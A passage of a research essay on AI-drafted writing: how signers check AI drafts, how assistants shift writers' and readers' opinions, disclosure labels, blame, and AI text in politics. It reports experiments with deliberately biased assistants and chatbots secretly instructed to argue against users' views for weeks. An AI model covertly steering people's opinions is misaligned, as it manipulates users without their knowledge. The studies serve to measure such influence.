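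Evidence about writers and editors is suggestive. In *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), 19 people wrote short opinion pieces with an AI assistant that completed their sentences, then explained their decisions while watching a replay. Several admired the AI's prose, and one thought its vocabulary made it sound like somebody who had researched the topic. That participant read the first few suggestions in full, then began accepting them without reading to the end.

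*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) had researchers edit abstracts without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They changed about 63 fewer characters on average in the AI-written ones, although those with doctorates changed them more. A light edit might mean that the editor was less careful or that the abstract needed less work, and the paper attributes the difference mainly to qualities of the text such as readability. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compared 1,209 conversations in which its model Claude produced a finished item, such as a document, with 8,621 in which it did not. When Claude produced a finished item, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context. But the two groups had different users and tasks, and users may have checked the finished items outside the chat.

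*Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language makes people more likely to accept wrong output, but says that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. A simple direct test would be to put the same false claim into a polished draft and a clumsy one and compare how often editors find it.

### Whether to draft first or edit first

People who write their own version before seeing a model's draft have something to compare it with. Two experiments support that order, though for ideas rather than accuracy. *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found with 60 participants that those who used a model from the start had fewer original ideas and gave themselves less credit for the result than those who thought on their own first.

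In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people wrote an essay from a set of documents, with access to a model either early or late. Those with late access, who started on their own, went back to the documents more and could use the model to check their thinking. Those with early access came up with fewer distinct arguments. But when time was short, late access did little to improve the essay.

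Neither experiment measured how many false claims people caught. The economist could compare the draft with her notes, but writing notes first helps only if the writer goes back and checks the draft against them.

### Whose opinion the text expresses

A signer can check every fact in a text and still publish a view that began with the model. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the others had an assistant, built on GPT-3, that the researchers had configured to argue for one side. People with an assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, according to Waldron's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). They were also more likely to take its side in a survey afterwards.

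A follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. It used more contentious questions, including the death penalty, standardised tests in schools and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that attitudes moved towards the assistant's position by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. They moved even among people who accepted none of the suggested text, so counting the words a model contributed would miss some of its influence. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, and telling participants about the bias did not reduce the shift.

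Bhat and colleagues explain how this might happen. They also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. On average, people with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it. Those whose assistant was critical of social media wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, while those whose assistant was favourable wrote more about global connections. The more suggestions people saw on a topic, the more they wrote about it in their own words. One interviewee had planned to write mainly about the benefits but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Interviewees felt in control because they could delete anything, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant showed them.

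The researchers deliberately biased these assistants, so the experiments show how a biased model can influence users, not how much an ordinary chatbot does. The economist also had a firm thesis before she opened the chat. A model would have had more influence on matters she had not thought about, such as which objections to answer.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested ordinary models in a setting much closer to hers. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each rated their agreement with three political propositions, and for each one listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from one of these, which participants could edit until it reflected their opinion. They changed it in only 23 per cent of cases, mostly in small ways. In 63 per cent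 of cases they preferred the AI version to their own.

About 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing which were the AI versions. On a 100-point scale, the AI versions made the same writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. The distortions were smaller, but still present, when the model worked from the writer's full paragraph. Most participants said they would not want AI to make them look more extreme. Yet in a second study with 669 writers, warnings about these effects did not reliably change how often they edited the text or which version they chose. Asking the model to preserve the writer's position didn't help either.

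The two lines of research point to different problems. In the experiments with biased assistants, the writers' opinions moved towards the text, so they agreed with it by the time they finished. In Röttger and colleagues' study, the AI text gave readers a different impression of the writers than the writers' own words did. That impression might sometimes be more accurate, since a person who writes awkwardly may sound less sure than she is. About half of the writers who preferred the AI version said it expressed their opinion better, but the study cannot show which version was closer to what they believed.

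In Goffman's terms the signer is still the principal, since she commits herself to the position in the text. But her agreement with it is weak evidence of whose view it was, because the model's suggestions may have produced that agreement. The opinion can still be hers, since people pick up opinions from columnists and friends all the time, and a politician may come round to an argument in a speechwriter's draft. It matters more whether she can give reasons for the view without the model's help. If she can, she has made it her own, wherever it came from. Models differ from columnists in scale, because columnists push their readers in different directions, while a popular assistant may push millions of writers the same way without their noticing.

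### A study with real bylines and known errors

A study with both real patients and known errors would give a much better idea of how well signers check. Biro and colleagues' simulation had no real patients, and the New York logs don't show which texts contained errors.

Suppose that several newspapers and journals recruited 200 regular contributors, who agreed that some of the drafts from their writing tool would contain planted errors over six months. Airport security tests its staff similarly, by inserting false images of weapons into X-ray scans. Each contributor would write five pieces to publish under their own name, and the tool would log their prompts, their edits and the sources they opened. Each draft would contain four errors: an invented statistic, a reference to a nonexistent work, a real source that does not support the claim, and a missing qualification. An editor who knew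 about the errors would remove any that remained before publication.

The researchers could then vary the conditions at random. Some drafts would be polished, and others would make the same claims in clumsy prose. Half of the contributors would write an outline before seeing the model's draft. Some drafts would come from a human assistant, to test whether people trust AI too much or are careless with any draft they are given. The main result would be the share of each type of error that contributors caught. The researchers would also have to count the correct sentences that contributors wrongly changed, because someone who deleted every number would catch every invented one.

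A study of opinion would ask contributors to state their position and their reasons before they started and again some weeks after publication. Readers would compare the published piece with the first statement.

If 200 people each checked text containing twenty errors, the study would record 4,000 results. Careful people tend to be careful every time, so each person's results would be correlated. With a moderate correlation of 0.2, the study could still detect a difference in the share of errors caught of about ten percentage points between two equal groups.

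Contributors who know that a draft may contain a planted error will probably check more carefully, so the result would be an upper limit on how much people ordinarily check. A cheaper study could avoid this problem by using drafts without planted errors. Publishers would keep the model's original drafts, and fact-checkers would later examine a sample to see how many false claims the signers had removed. This study would need far more drafts, because the newest models make fewer errors, and it would count only errors that the fact-checkers could find.

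## Whether disclosure changes what readers believe and whom they trust

If signers miss errors in the drafts they approve, a label might make readers more cautious. Suppose the local newspaper printed the commentary on water charges under the notice "AI generated". Readers might be less convinced that households should pay by the litre, and they might think less of the economist or the newspaper. They might doubt the 23 per cent figure, but also the figures that are correct. If somebody later showed that the 23 per cent figure was invented, readers might blame the economist more or less than if she had not disclosed her use of the chatbot.

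These effects need not go together. Researchers have run many experiments on agreement, judged accuracy and trust, and very few on blame.

### Agreement with the message

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether disclosure changes readers' agreement with a message, an experiment from July 2024. The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, a paid survey website, and kept the 1,601 who passed an attention check. Each participant read a message about one of four little-discussed issues, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. OpenAI's GPT-4o had actually written all the messages, and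 the researchers had edited them only to correct factual errors.

Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading. The messages shifted their ratings by 9.74 points on average. Of those who saw a label, 92.0 per cent believed the label, but the labels did not significantly change their support, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

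The study was large enough to rule out a big effect from the AI label. People who saw it moved 0.11 points more than people who saw no label, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of −1.73 to 1.96. So the label probably removed less than a fifth of the messages' effect, if it removed any. The human expert label may still have a slight advantage over the AI label. Among participants who believed their label, those with the AI label moved 1.82 points less than those with the human one, a difference just short of statistical significance. Older people reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

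Gallegos and colleagues point out that the wording may have mattered, because "expert" may have offset any negative effect of "AI". The messages also had no named author or outlet, and they relied on evidence, which may persuade people regardless of who supplies it.

A British experiment found much the same with a blunter label. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 adults an article about universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence". The participants came from a panel recruited by random sampling of postal addresses, which represents the public better than a paid survey site does. Support for the policy was almost the same with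 and without the label. But the researchers measured support only after people had read the article, and if the article persuaded nobody, a label could not have made it less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring support both before and after reading.

Other experiments do find an effect on agreement. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Ji and Zhang found that an "AI-written" label made corrections of false health claims less persuasive, and that strong arguments made up for only part of the loss. In Garcia, Qian and Palminteri's *A moral Turing test* (2026), people guessed whether a person or a model had written a justification for a choice and said whether they agreed with it. They did not prefer the human justifications overall, but they showed a systematic bias against AI. A label therefore sometimes makes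 a text less convincing, but it does not reliably protect readers from persuasion. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) makes this point to lawmakers and recommends considering other measures too, such as teaching media literacy.

### Judged accuracy

The same British participants did rate the labelled article as less accurate, by 0.163 points on a five-point scale (about 4 per cent of its range), and they were slightly less interested in learning more about the policy.

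Before reading, half of the participants saw a short explanation of what generative AI is and how news media use it. The explanation reduced the loss of perceived accuracy caused by the label by 0.160 points, although Wang and colleagues had expected it to make the label more damaging. This implies a drop of roughly 0.24 points among people who hadn't seen the explanation and 0.08 among those who had. Some of the penalty therefore seems to come from unfamiliarity with generative AI. In mid-2024, more than half of those asked had heard little or nothing about it or weren't sure, so the penalty may be smaller now if familiarity has grown.

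*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that the label lowered readers' ratings of true and false headlines by similar amounts, although a label would be most useful if it made readers doubt false claims more than true ones. The study showed 1,976 Americans news headlines in the style of Facebook posts, half of them true and half false, and asked either how accurate the headlines were or how likely people would be to share them. The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered the ratings by 2.66 percentage points, while a label saying that the headline was false lowered them by 9.33. The AI label's effect was also similar for headlines written by people and by ChatGPT.

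The Debrief reported a later study in which disclosure made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect with headlines, so the result would need to be replicated before anyone based a policy on it.

### What readers think "AI-generated" means

Altay and Gilardi then asked why the label lowers ratings. In March 2024 they recruited 3,003 people in the United States and Britain and gave different groups different explanations of the label. The table shows how much the label lowered ratings on a six-point scale, averaged over accuracy and willingness to share.

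| What participants learned about the label "AI-generated" | Change compared with unlabelled headlines |
|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.10 |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |
| A journalist chose the topic, and AI wrote a first draft from the journalist's sources | Not significant |
| A journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style | Not significant |

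People who received no explanation of the label "AI-generated" reacted like people who had read that AI did everything. When asked what the label meant, they also agreed most strongly that AI wrote the whole article. So the penalty seems to apply to text with no human involvement, which a label on curated text isn't meant to indicate.

Newsrooms can try to avoid this misunderstanding with a milder word. Patrick Merle, Erika Schneider and Mitch Krueger compared three labels in a 2026 study in *Journalism*, announced in Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*. Their 415 American participants read a short story about a fashion trend, attributed either to Reuters or to a company blog, with one of the labels near the headline. On a seven-point scale of how believable, accurate and authentic the message was, the story averaged 5.03 when labeled "AI-influenced",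 4.41 when labeled "AI-assisted" and 3.85 when labeled "AI-generated".

That difference is much larger than the one between a label and no label in the British experiment. But every article in this study carried a label, so the study cannot show whether "AI-influenced" harms a publisher compared with no label. The study also excluded 53 people who could not say which label they had seen. Ordinary readers who skim a page are presumably even less likely to notice the wording.

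A footnote's definition of "AI-generated" included human editing of the AI's text, so the label that scored worst described something close to what the economist did. This is in some tension with Altay and Gilardi's finding that mentioning a journalist's role removed the penalty. Perhaps people read the label but not the footnote, whereas Altay and Gilardi asked their participants to repeat the definition back.

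### Trust in the signer and the outlet

Readers can doubt an article without losing trust in its publisher. In the Florida State University study, the labels did not significantly change the source's credibility, although readers trusted Reuters more than the blog whichever label they saw. *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”* (Licenji and Hoxha, 2026) reviewed 47 studies of AI in news and likewise found no consistent penalty. Most comparisons showed no difference between news attributed to AI and news attributed to people. Only ten studies tested disclosure itself, and most of these found no effect or an effect only under certain conditions. Readers were more likely to be sceptical when a disclosure implied full automation and did not mention human oversight.

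Several experiments do find a cost:

- In *AI in the newsroom* (2026), 1,261 Germans read descriptions of a fictional online news outlet. They trusted it less if generative AI produced its news than if trained journalists did, especially for politics.
- Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026), in *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, tested disclosures of particular tasks on 683 people. Every disclosure made the news seem less trustworthy, although some did so more than others.
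- University of Kansas' *Study finds readers trust news less when AI is involved* describes an experiment with a story about the sweetener aspartame under five bylines, from "staff writer" to "artificial intelligence". Trust was lower when AI was involved, even though readers did not understand how much it had done.

The German participants had only a description of how the outlet worked. People who have just read a clear and sensible article have other grounds for judging it, which may partly explain why studies of complete articles often find smaller effects.

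Academic authors face a similar loss of trust. Niszczota and Conway (2023), in *Judgments of research co-created by generative AI*, asked 402 people about a researcher who delegates parts of a project to either a doctoral student or a language model. Participants found delegating to the model less acceptable, by 0.78 standard deviations, a large difference, and had less trust in that researcher to oversee future projects. The comparison is close to the one between Professor Smith, who worked with a postdoc, and Professor Jones, who worked with a model. Participants did not trust the two kinds of researcher equally, even if Hurshman and colleagues are right that Smith and Jones are equally authors. The experiment dates from the first months of ChatGPT, and people who now use such tools every day may have different attitudes.

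Outside news, disclosing AI help sometimes does not reduce trust. In the first experiment of *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency*, people's trust in another player did not differ significantly when they knew that AI had helped write the player's message. *Man vs. machine*, a study of research blogs in eleven countries, also found that readers did not distrust AI text when they knew who or what had written it. However, the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that people think less of creative writing when they learn that AI wrote all or part of it, and that the researchers had little success in reducing this bias. Perhaps readers want contact with the person behind a story but read a research summary mainly for the information.

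Readers' trust also depends on when they learn that AI was used. In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people on public health messages, disclosure at the outset made the messages less credible, and readers retained 17 per cent less of the information, but the institution kept its credibility. Readers who learned about the AI only afterwards thought the source much less trustworthy. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025) found in preliminary results from 997 people that bylines naming AI from the start did no significant harm, while late disclosure of concealed use damaged the credibility of both the article and its source.

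This is a good argument for disclosing AI use if discovery is likely. But readers in the health experiment did not suspect AI when nobody mentioned it, and outside an experiment nobody tells them afterwards. An author who expects never to be caught may lose less by staying silent, which fits the low disclosure rates in academic papers.

### How much detail to give

If a bare label makes readers imagine too much automation, a fuller statement might correct them. Altay and Gilardi cite an experiment by Toff and Simon in which readers thought labelled articles less trustworthy, though not less accurate, and the loss of trust was much smaller when the article listed the sources the AI had used. Unlike a label, a list of sources lets a reader check a claim. It would also have exposed the 23 per cent figure, which has no source.

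More detailed disclosure does not always help the publisher. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) gave 40 participants political and lifestyle news with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. About two-thirds preferred the detailed version, and most of the others wanted to be able to look up the details. Prajod and colleagues conclude that not every disclosure reduces trust, but that readers' wish for transparency can conflict with their trust in AI-assisted news.

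Newsrooms have also tried disclosing their use of AI. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust* describes statements that generally covered how the newsroom had used AI, why, and how people had overseen it. A journalist had reviewed every item, so this evidence is the closest to carefully curated journalism. The results for trust were mixed. They come from readers who accepted an invitation at the end of the statement to take a survey, so they leave out people who did not notice the statement or did not care about it.

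People's behavior may also differ from what they say. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either an agency photograph or a similar AI image, with or without a label, and measured demand for the outlet's newsletter. Demand hardly changed, and participants were poor at remembering where the picture had come from.

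### Blame for an error

No experiment appears to measure whom readers blame when a published text turns out to be wrong after its signer disclosed using AI. Earp and colleagues' story about Robin comes close, since participants knew how Robin had produced a harmful blog post. But they learned this from the researchers, who did not vary whether Robin had told the blog's readers, so the study can't show whether disclosing AI use in advance reduces blame.

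The closest other evidence concerns bank loans. In Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues' *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), 1,801 people across four studies considered a mistake by a two-member lending team without being told which member caused it. They rated one human member's responsibility from 0 to 100, and in some versions they imagined being that person.

| Mistake | Whose responsibility | With an AI teammate | With a human teammate |
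|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (study 1) | Their own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsification or irresponsible lending (study 2) | Another person's | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| Filing error (study 2) | Another person's | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Irresponsible lending (study 3) | Their own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discrimination (study 4) | Another person's | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| Discrimination (study 4) | Their own | 55.6 | 45.3 |

People held the human more responsible every time, even when they were the human themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues support the explanation that people see an AI as acting within limits that others set, so the human seems to be the one with a real choice. If this carries over to publishing, the economist could not expect saying "a chatbot drafted this" to shift blame away from her, and it might attract more. However, a signer has more control over the result than a member of a lending team does. The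 researchers also did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their analysis in advance.

### Why these results can all be true

This is partly because people form opinions and judge facts differently. Someone can weigh the argument that families who use more water should pay more without knowing who wrote it, but the source matters more for a claim that consumption fell by 23 per cent, which the reader cannot check from the page. Wang and colleagues suggest another reason: support for a policy rests on settled political views, which a single article rarely shifts. Gallegos and colleagues' participants had no such settled views, and their opinions moved by nearly ten points with or without a label.

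This does not explain why one team found a loss of perceived accuracy and the other did not. Their labels differed, and "an expert AI model" sounds more competent than "ChatGPT". Their participants differed too, and people on Prolific tend to know more about AI text than the general public. The penalties are also small, at a few per cent of the scale, so a study with a few hundred participants can easily miss one. Licenji and Hoxha count mostly null results, some of which probably come from studies too small to detect such a loss.

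The studies also make different comparisons. Gallegos and colleagues compared an AI label with no label and with a human expert label, the Florida State University study compared different AI labels, and the experiments on late disclosure compared disclosing AI use with having it exposed. The comparisons with no label are the most relevant for a publisher who wants to know how adding one will affect readers. They generally show a small loss of perceived accuracy and little change in agreement.

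### Labels for heavily curated text

Labelling the economist's commentary "AI generated" would wrongly suggest to most readers that no person was involved. "AI-influenced" would understate the model's role, because the model composed most of the text. Since the mildest label gets the best ratings, publishers have a motive to choose it regardless of how they produced the text. The European code limits this freedom by offering a choice between "AI generated" and "AI modified", but neither label describes who checked what.

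A sentence or two would be more accurate than a bare label: "A chatbot drafted this article from the author's notes. The author rewrote parts of it, and our opinion editor checked every figure against its source." Altay and Gilardi's results suggest that readers would also penalise this less. But it would reassure them just as much if the editor had checked nothing, and they would then trust an invented figure more than they would with a bare label.

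Labelling some text may also change how readers judge unlabelled text. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users a mixture of real and AI-made pictures. Labels made the labelled pictures seem less authentic and the unlabelled ones more authentic, though the second effect was only about a fifth as large. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect on unlabelled headlines, so it may be specific to images. If it also occurs with text, the European exception for reviewed articles would give a little extra credibility to every unlabelled article, including those whose publishers falsely claim to have reviewed them.

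### An experiment on disclosed errors

A study of blame could use the water commentary itself, under the name of an invented economist and newspaper. Participants would be randomly assigned to one of four versions:

1. nobody ever mentions AI;
2. the article carries the label "AI generated";
3. the article explains what the chatbot did and what the economist and the editor checked;
4. the article does not mention AI, but the newspaper reveals its use a week later.

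After a week, all participants would return. Half of each group would read a correction saying that no study supports the 23 per cent figure, and the other half would read an unrelated notice, to separate the effect of the error from the effect of the AI. Participants would then rate their agreement with the thesis, the accuracy of the other claims, and their trust in the economist and the newspaper. They would rate blame separately for the economist, the editor, the newspaper and the chatbot's developer, because dividing 100 points among the four could not show whether disclosure led people to blame everyone more.

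In *The differential consequences of correcting misinformation for high and low credibility sources*, Dobbs, Butler and Swire-Thompson (2026) had participants read about a doctor or a politician who had said something inaccurate. Some corrections specified whether the inaccuracy was intentional. A correction to the water commentary could similarly say whether the economist had looked for the study and misread it or had never looked for it.

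In Nyilasy and colleagues' studies, ratings of responsibility had a standard deviation of roughly 25 points, so detecting a five-point difference between two groups takes about 400 people in each, or 3,200 for the whole design. Disclosure might lower the ratings if readers forgive an economist who warned them, or raise them if readers decide that someone who knew a chatbot had drafted her article had even less excuse for not checking it.

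## Whether naming a responsible person holds political persuaders to account

A reader who doubts the 23 per cent figure in the newspaper or the journal can write to an editor. The economist's open letter to voters has no editor, but her name is on it, and voters can refuse to elect her. Politics has long relied on this kind of accountability, naming the politician who used a speechwriter or the sponsor who paid for the message.

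Naming a responsible person holds political persuaders to account if that person is in fact responsible for the text and has read it, and if rivals and reporters can find out what it said. When people did all the writing, the cost usually ensured that these conditions were met. A campaign could afford only a few versions of a letter, and somebody in the office knew what was in each. But a campaign with a language model can send a different letter to every household.

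### How much political text AI drafts

In the summer of 2026, the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US House of Representatives, filed an amendment to a defence bill. The amendment's garbled summary included a time stamp and the words "Claude responded", which an aide had copied from a chat window. Luna defended the aide and said that most staff use AI, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The summary broke no rule in Congress, although leftover chatbot text of this kind can lead to a one-year ban on arXiv.

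The House forbids staff to enter constituents' personal information into a chatbot, generate deepfakes or let a chatbot finalise legislation. But nobody the Post asked knew of the House or Senate formally disciplining anyone for breaking the AI rules, and most of the staff did not know the rules. In practice, each office decides for itself. Senator Elissa Slotkin does not let her staff generate final products such as floor speeches, and her office makes unannounced checks. An aide in another office is exploring whether a chatbot can learn to write in his boss's voice from past statements.

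Detection software gives a rough idea of how much political text is AI-generated. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the Congressional Record through Pangram, the detector used in the audit of American newspapers. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on older parliamentary texts and AI-written versions of them, then applied it to recent written statements from the British Parliament and motions from the Swedish one. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) used Pangram on the websites, emails and X posts of candidates in American elections from 2023 to 2025.

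| Texts | Share flagged | What the detector looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Floor speeches in the US Congress | About 3% | Text written largely by AI |
| "Extensions of remarks", which members of Congress add to the record without delivering them | 26% | Text written largely by AI |
| British written statements, January to April 2026 | 15.5% | At least one AI paragraph |
| Swedish motions, 2025–26 session | 9.4% | At least one AI paragraph |
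| American campaign text, 2023–25 | 7.6% | Text written wholly or partly by AI |

The highest figure is for extensions of remarks, which have little effect on policy because many are congratulations or commendations. The British figure needs a correction for false alarms. The same detector flagged 2.4 per cent of statements from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and 3.5 per cent of those from 2022, when hardly any minister's office can have been using a chatbot. Official prose therefore seems to have been drifting away from the detector's training texts even without chatbots, which may account for some of the later rise. When run on whole statements instead of single paragraphs, the detector flagged 2.1 per cent in 2026, up from 0.1 per cent in 2021. In Sweden the whole-text figure reached 6.5 per cent.

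Suvanto and colleagues found no disclosure of AI use in the British or Swedish texts, although the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an international organisation of parliaments, recommends labelling AI-assisted documents with the tool and its version. Gueorguieva and colleagues found only one campaign website that mentioned AI, and it did not specify which content AI had produced.

The 7.6 per cent probably understates campaigns' use of AI. In the American Association of Political Consultants' *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), 83 per cent of the 213 members surveyed used AI for work at least weekly, up from 59 per cent a year earlier. Much of that work is internal, such as summarising research, but in Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*, 59 per cent of the 68 professionals surveyed said they used it to draft copy. Detectors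 may also miss AI text that people have edited. Gueorguieva and colleagues found no AI content from 48 per cent of the 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI tools, although some of those tools only manage phone calls or transcribe meetings.

Letters to constituents are private, so the evidence about them comes mainly from politicians. In PoliticsHome's *I use artificial intelligence as an MP*, a British MP describes a chatbot that the office has set up with the MP's policies, priorities and red lines. It drafts replies, which a person always checks, edits and personalises. If the account is accurate, this is conscientious curation. Another MP, Labour's Mike Reader, told PoliticsHome that he receives more than 500 emails a week, and that many MPs use ChatGPT every day for letters and speeches. His staff listen for telltale phrases such as "I rise to speak". That phrase appeared 601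 times in about eight months, compared with 227 in the same part of 2023. The increase fits his suspicion but doesn't show who was using a chatbot.

Many of the emails MPs answer are AI text too. EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies' Workload* (2026) cites a Guardian report that about half of the emails reaching one Labour MP's office involve some form of AI. In *The Slop Gap*, Davey (2026) thinks the public applies a double standard, using AI in almost every part of daily life while expecting politicians to do without it.

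### How much AI text changes political opinions

Researchers first tested single messages, the format closest to the economist's letter. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports three experiments from late 2022, in which 4,829 Americans rated their support for a policy before and after reading a short text. Some read messages by OpenAI's GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the control groups read something unrelated. In some conditions, according to Stanford Sociology's summary of the paper, people had picked the message from a set of AI drafts, much as the economist picked the third of four.

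*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared British participants who read a message from a model with those who exchanged messages with it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had people chat by text about a British policy with an AI system, a member of the public or an elite debater. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They researched the issues in advance and could earn cash prizes.

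These participants knew they were discussing politics, and researchers paid them to do it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied a setting closer to ordinary life by giving 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some people's chatbots had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Others used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

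| Study | What participants received | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* | One short message | 2 to 4 points on a 101-point scale |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | One message from GPT-4o | About 7 points |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | One conversation with GPT-4o | About 10 points |
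| Hackenburg and colleagues | One conversation with a member of the public | 4.7 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | One conversation with an elite debater | 8.3 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | One conversation with AI | About 13 points |
| Velez and colleagues | One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations |

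To illustrate the last two results, Velez and colleagues treated answers about a monthly payment of $1,500 as votes in an imaginary referendum. The open conversation moved 21 per cent of the votes and the hidden persuasion moved 1 per cent, too little to distinguish from zero. The subject rarely came up, and after five weeks only a third of the people in the hidden condition had encountered it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40 per cent still never encountered it.

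Talking to a persuasive AI system can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), it raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than ten percentage points. But that paper, too, warns that such conversations may be hard to arrange outside a paid survey.

The most useful finding for the economist's letter is that AI beat the debaters through speed and length. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A letter has a fixed length and its writer has plenty of time, so that advantage largely disappears. A model probably would not make her letter much more persuasive than a good speechwriter would, but it would cost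 far less.

A conversation also leaves the signer much less control. The economist can read her letter before she sends it, but if she put a chatbot on her campaign website, it would answer voters without anyone approving its replies first. She could write its instructions, test it and read some of the transcripts afterwards, but she could not choose among drafts or correct them. A signature therefore guarantees least for the most persuasive kind of AI text. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns already use AI to exchange texts with voters.

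### A candidate who signs her own letter

The letter in the water-charges example is the easiest case for holding a persuader to account by name. The economist exists, she chose the thesis and she could have read every sentence. She also has an opponent with a motive to check her facts, which a newspaper contributor usually lacks. A rival candidate who asks for the study behind the 23 per cent figure will find that there isn't one, and can tell the voters. But in a small city with one reporter and an inattentive rival, the figure might go unchallenged until polling day.

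A candidate's signature on a letter is more useful for holding her to promises than to facts. If the letter promises to exempt large families from the new charges, she cannot excuse herself by saying that a model wrote the sentence, and voters can see later whether she kept her word. Later events won't expose an invented statistic in the same way, and she may have won by the time somebody checks it.

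Politicians nevertheless seem to care about who composed the words. In November 2026 a photograph showed an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking ChatGPT how to make a speech "a little more emotive". Downing Street responded that Burnham writes "most of his own speeches" (Lloyd, 2026, *No 10 says PM writes 'most of his own speeches'*). The reply concerned credit, as nobody had doubted that Burnham would answer for the speech. Earlier prime ministers also had speechwriters. The statement makes sense if voters take a politician's words as evidence of what the person they elected is like.

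AI may distort that evidence. Röttger and colleagues found that AI versions made ordinary writers seem more extreme and more confident than their own paragraphs did. Decker had a model score the Congressional Record for ideology and found that AI-written speeches were more socially progressive within both parties, by about 30 per cent of the gap between the parties. Substantive bills showed no such shift. Decker suspects that the shift comes from the models' writing style and the kinds of speeches members use AI to write. If so, a voter might misjudge a candidate's views from a speech even if the candidate could defend every sentence in it.

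### A sponsor who pays for thousands of versions

Suppose an association of landlords supports water charges and pays a consultant to write to 40,000 households. The consultant could use a language model to send pensioners a letter about smaller bills for people who live alone, and large families a letter about leaking pipes that doesn't mention that their own bills would rise. Each letter names the association and might be accurate. But nobody at the association has read more than a few of them, and a reporter or opponent sees only those that somebody passes on.

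A family can still tell from the sponsor's name whose interest the letter serves, which is a good reason to discount it. But no one can discover from the name that the association told different households different things. When a campaign printed one leaflet, every reader could see and criticize the whole message.

The video advertisements of the 2026 American midterm elections show that campaigns will use AI under their own names. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) put spending on promoting these ads at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 per cent did not disclose its use, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). American law requires political advertisements on television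 to identify their sponsor, so viewers could usually tell who had paid, but this did not help them tell whether a scene had happened. One video showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a fabricated monologue.

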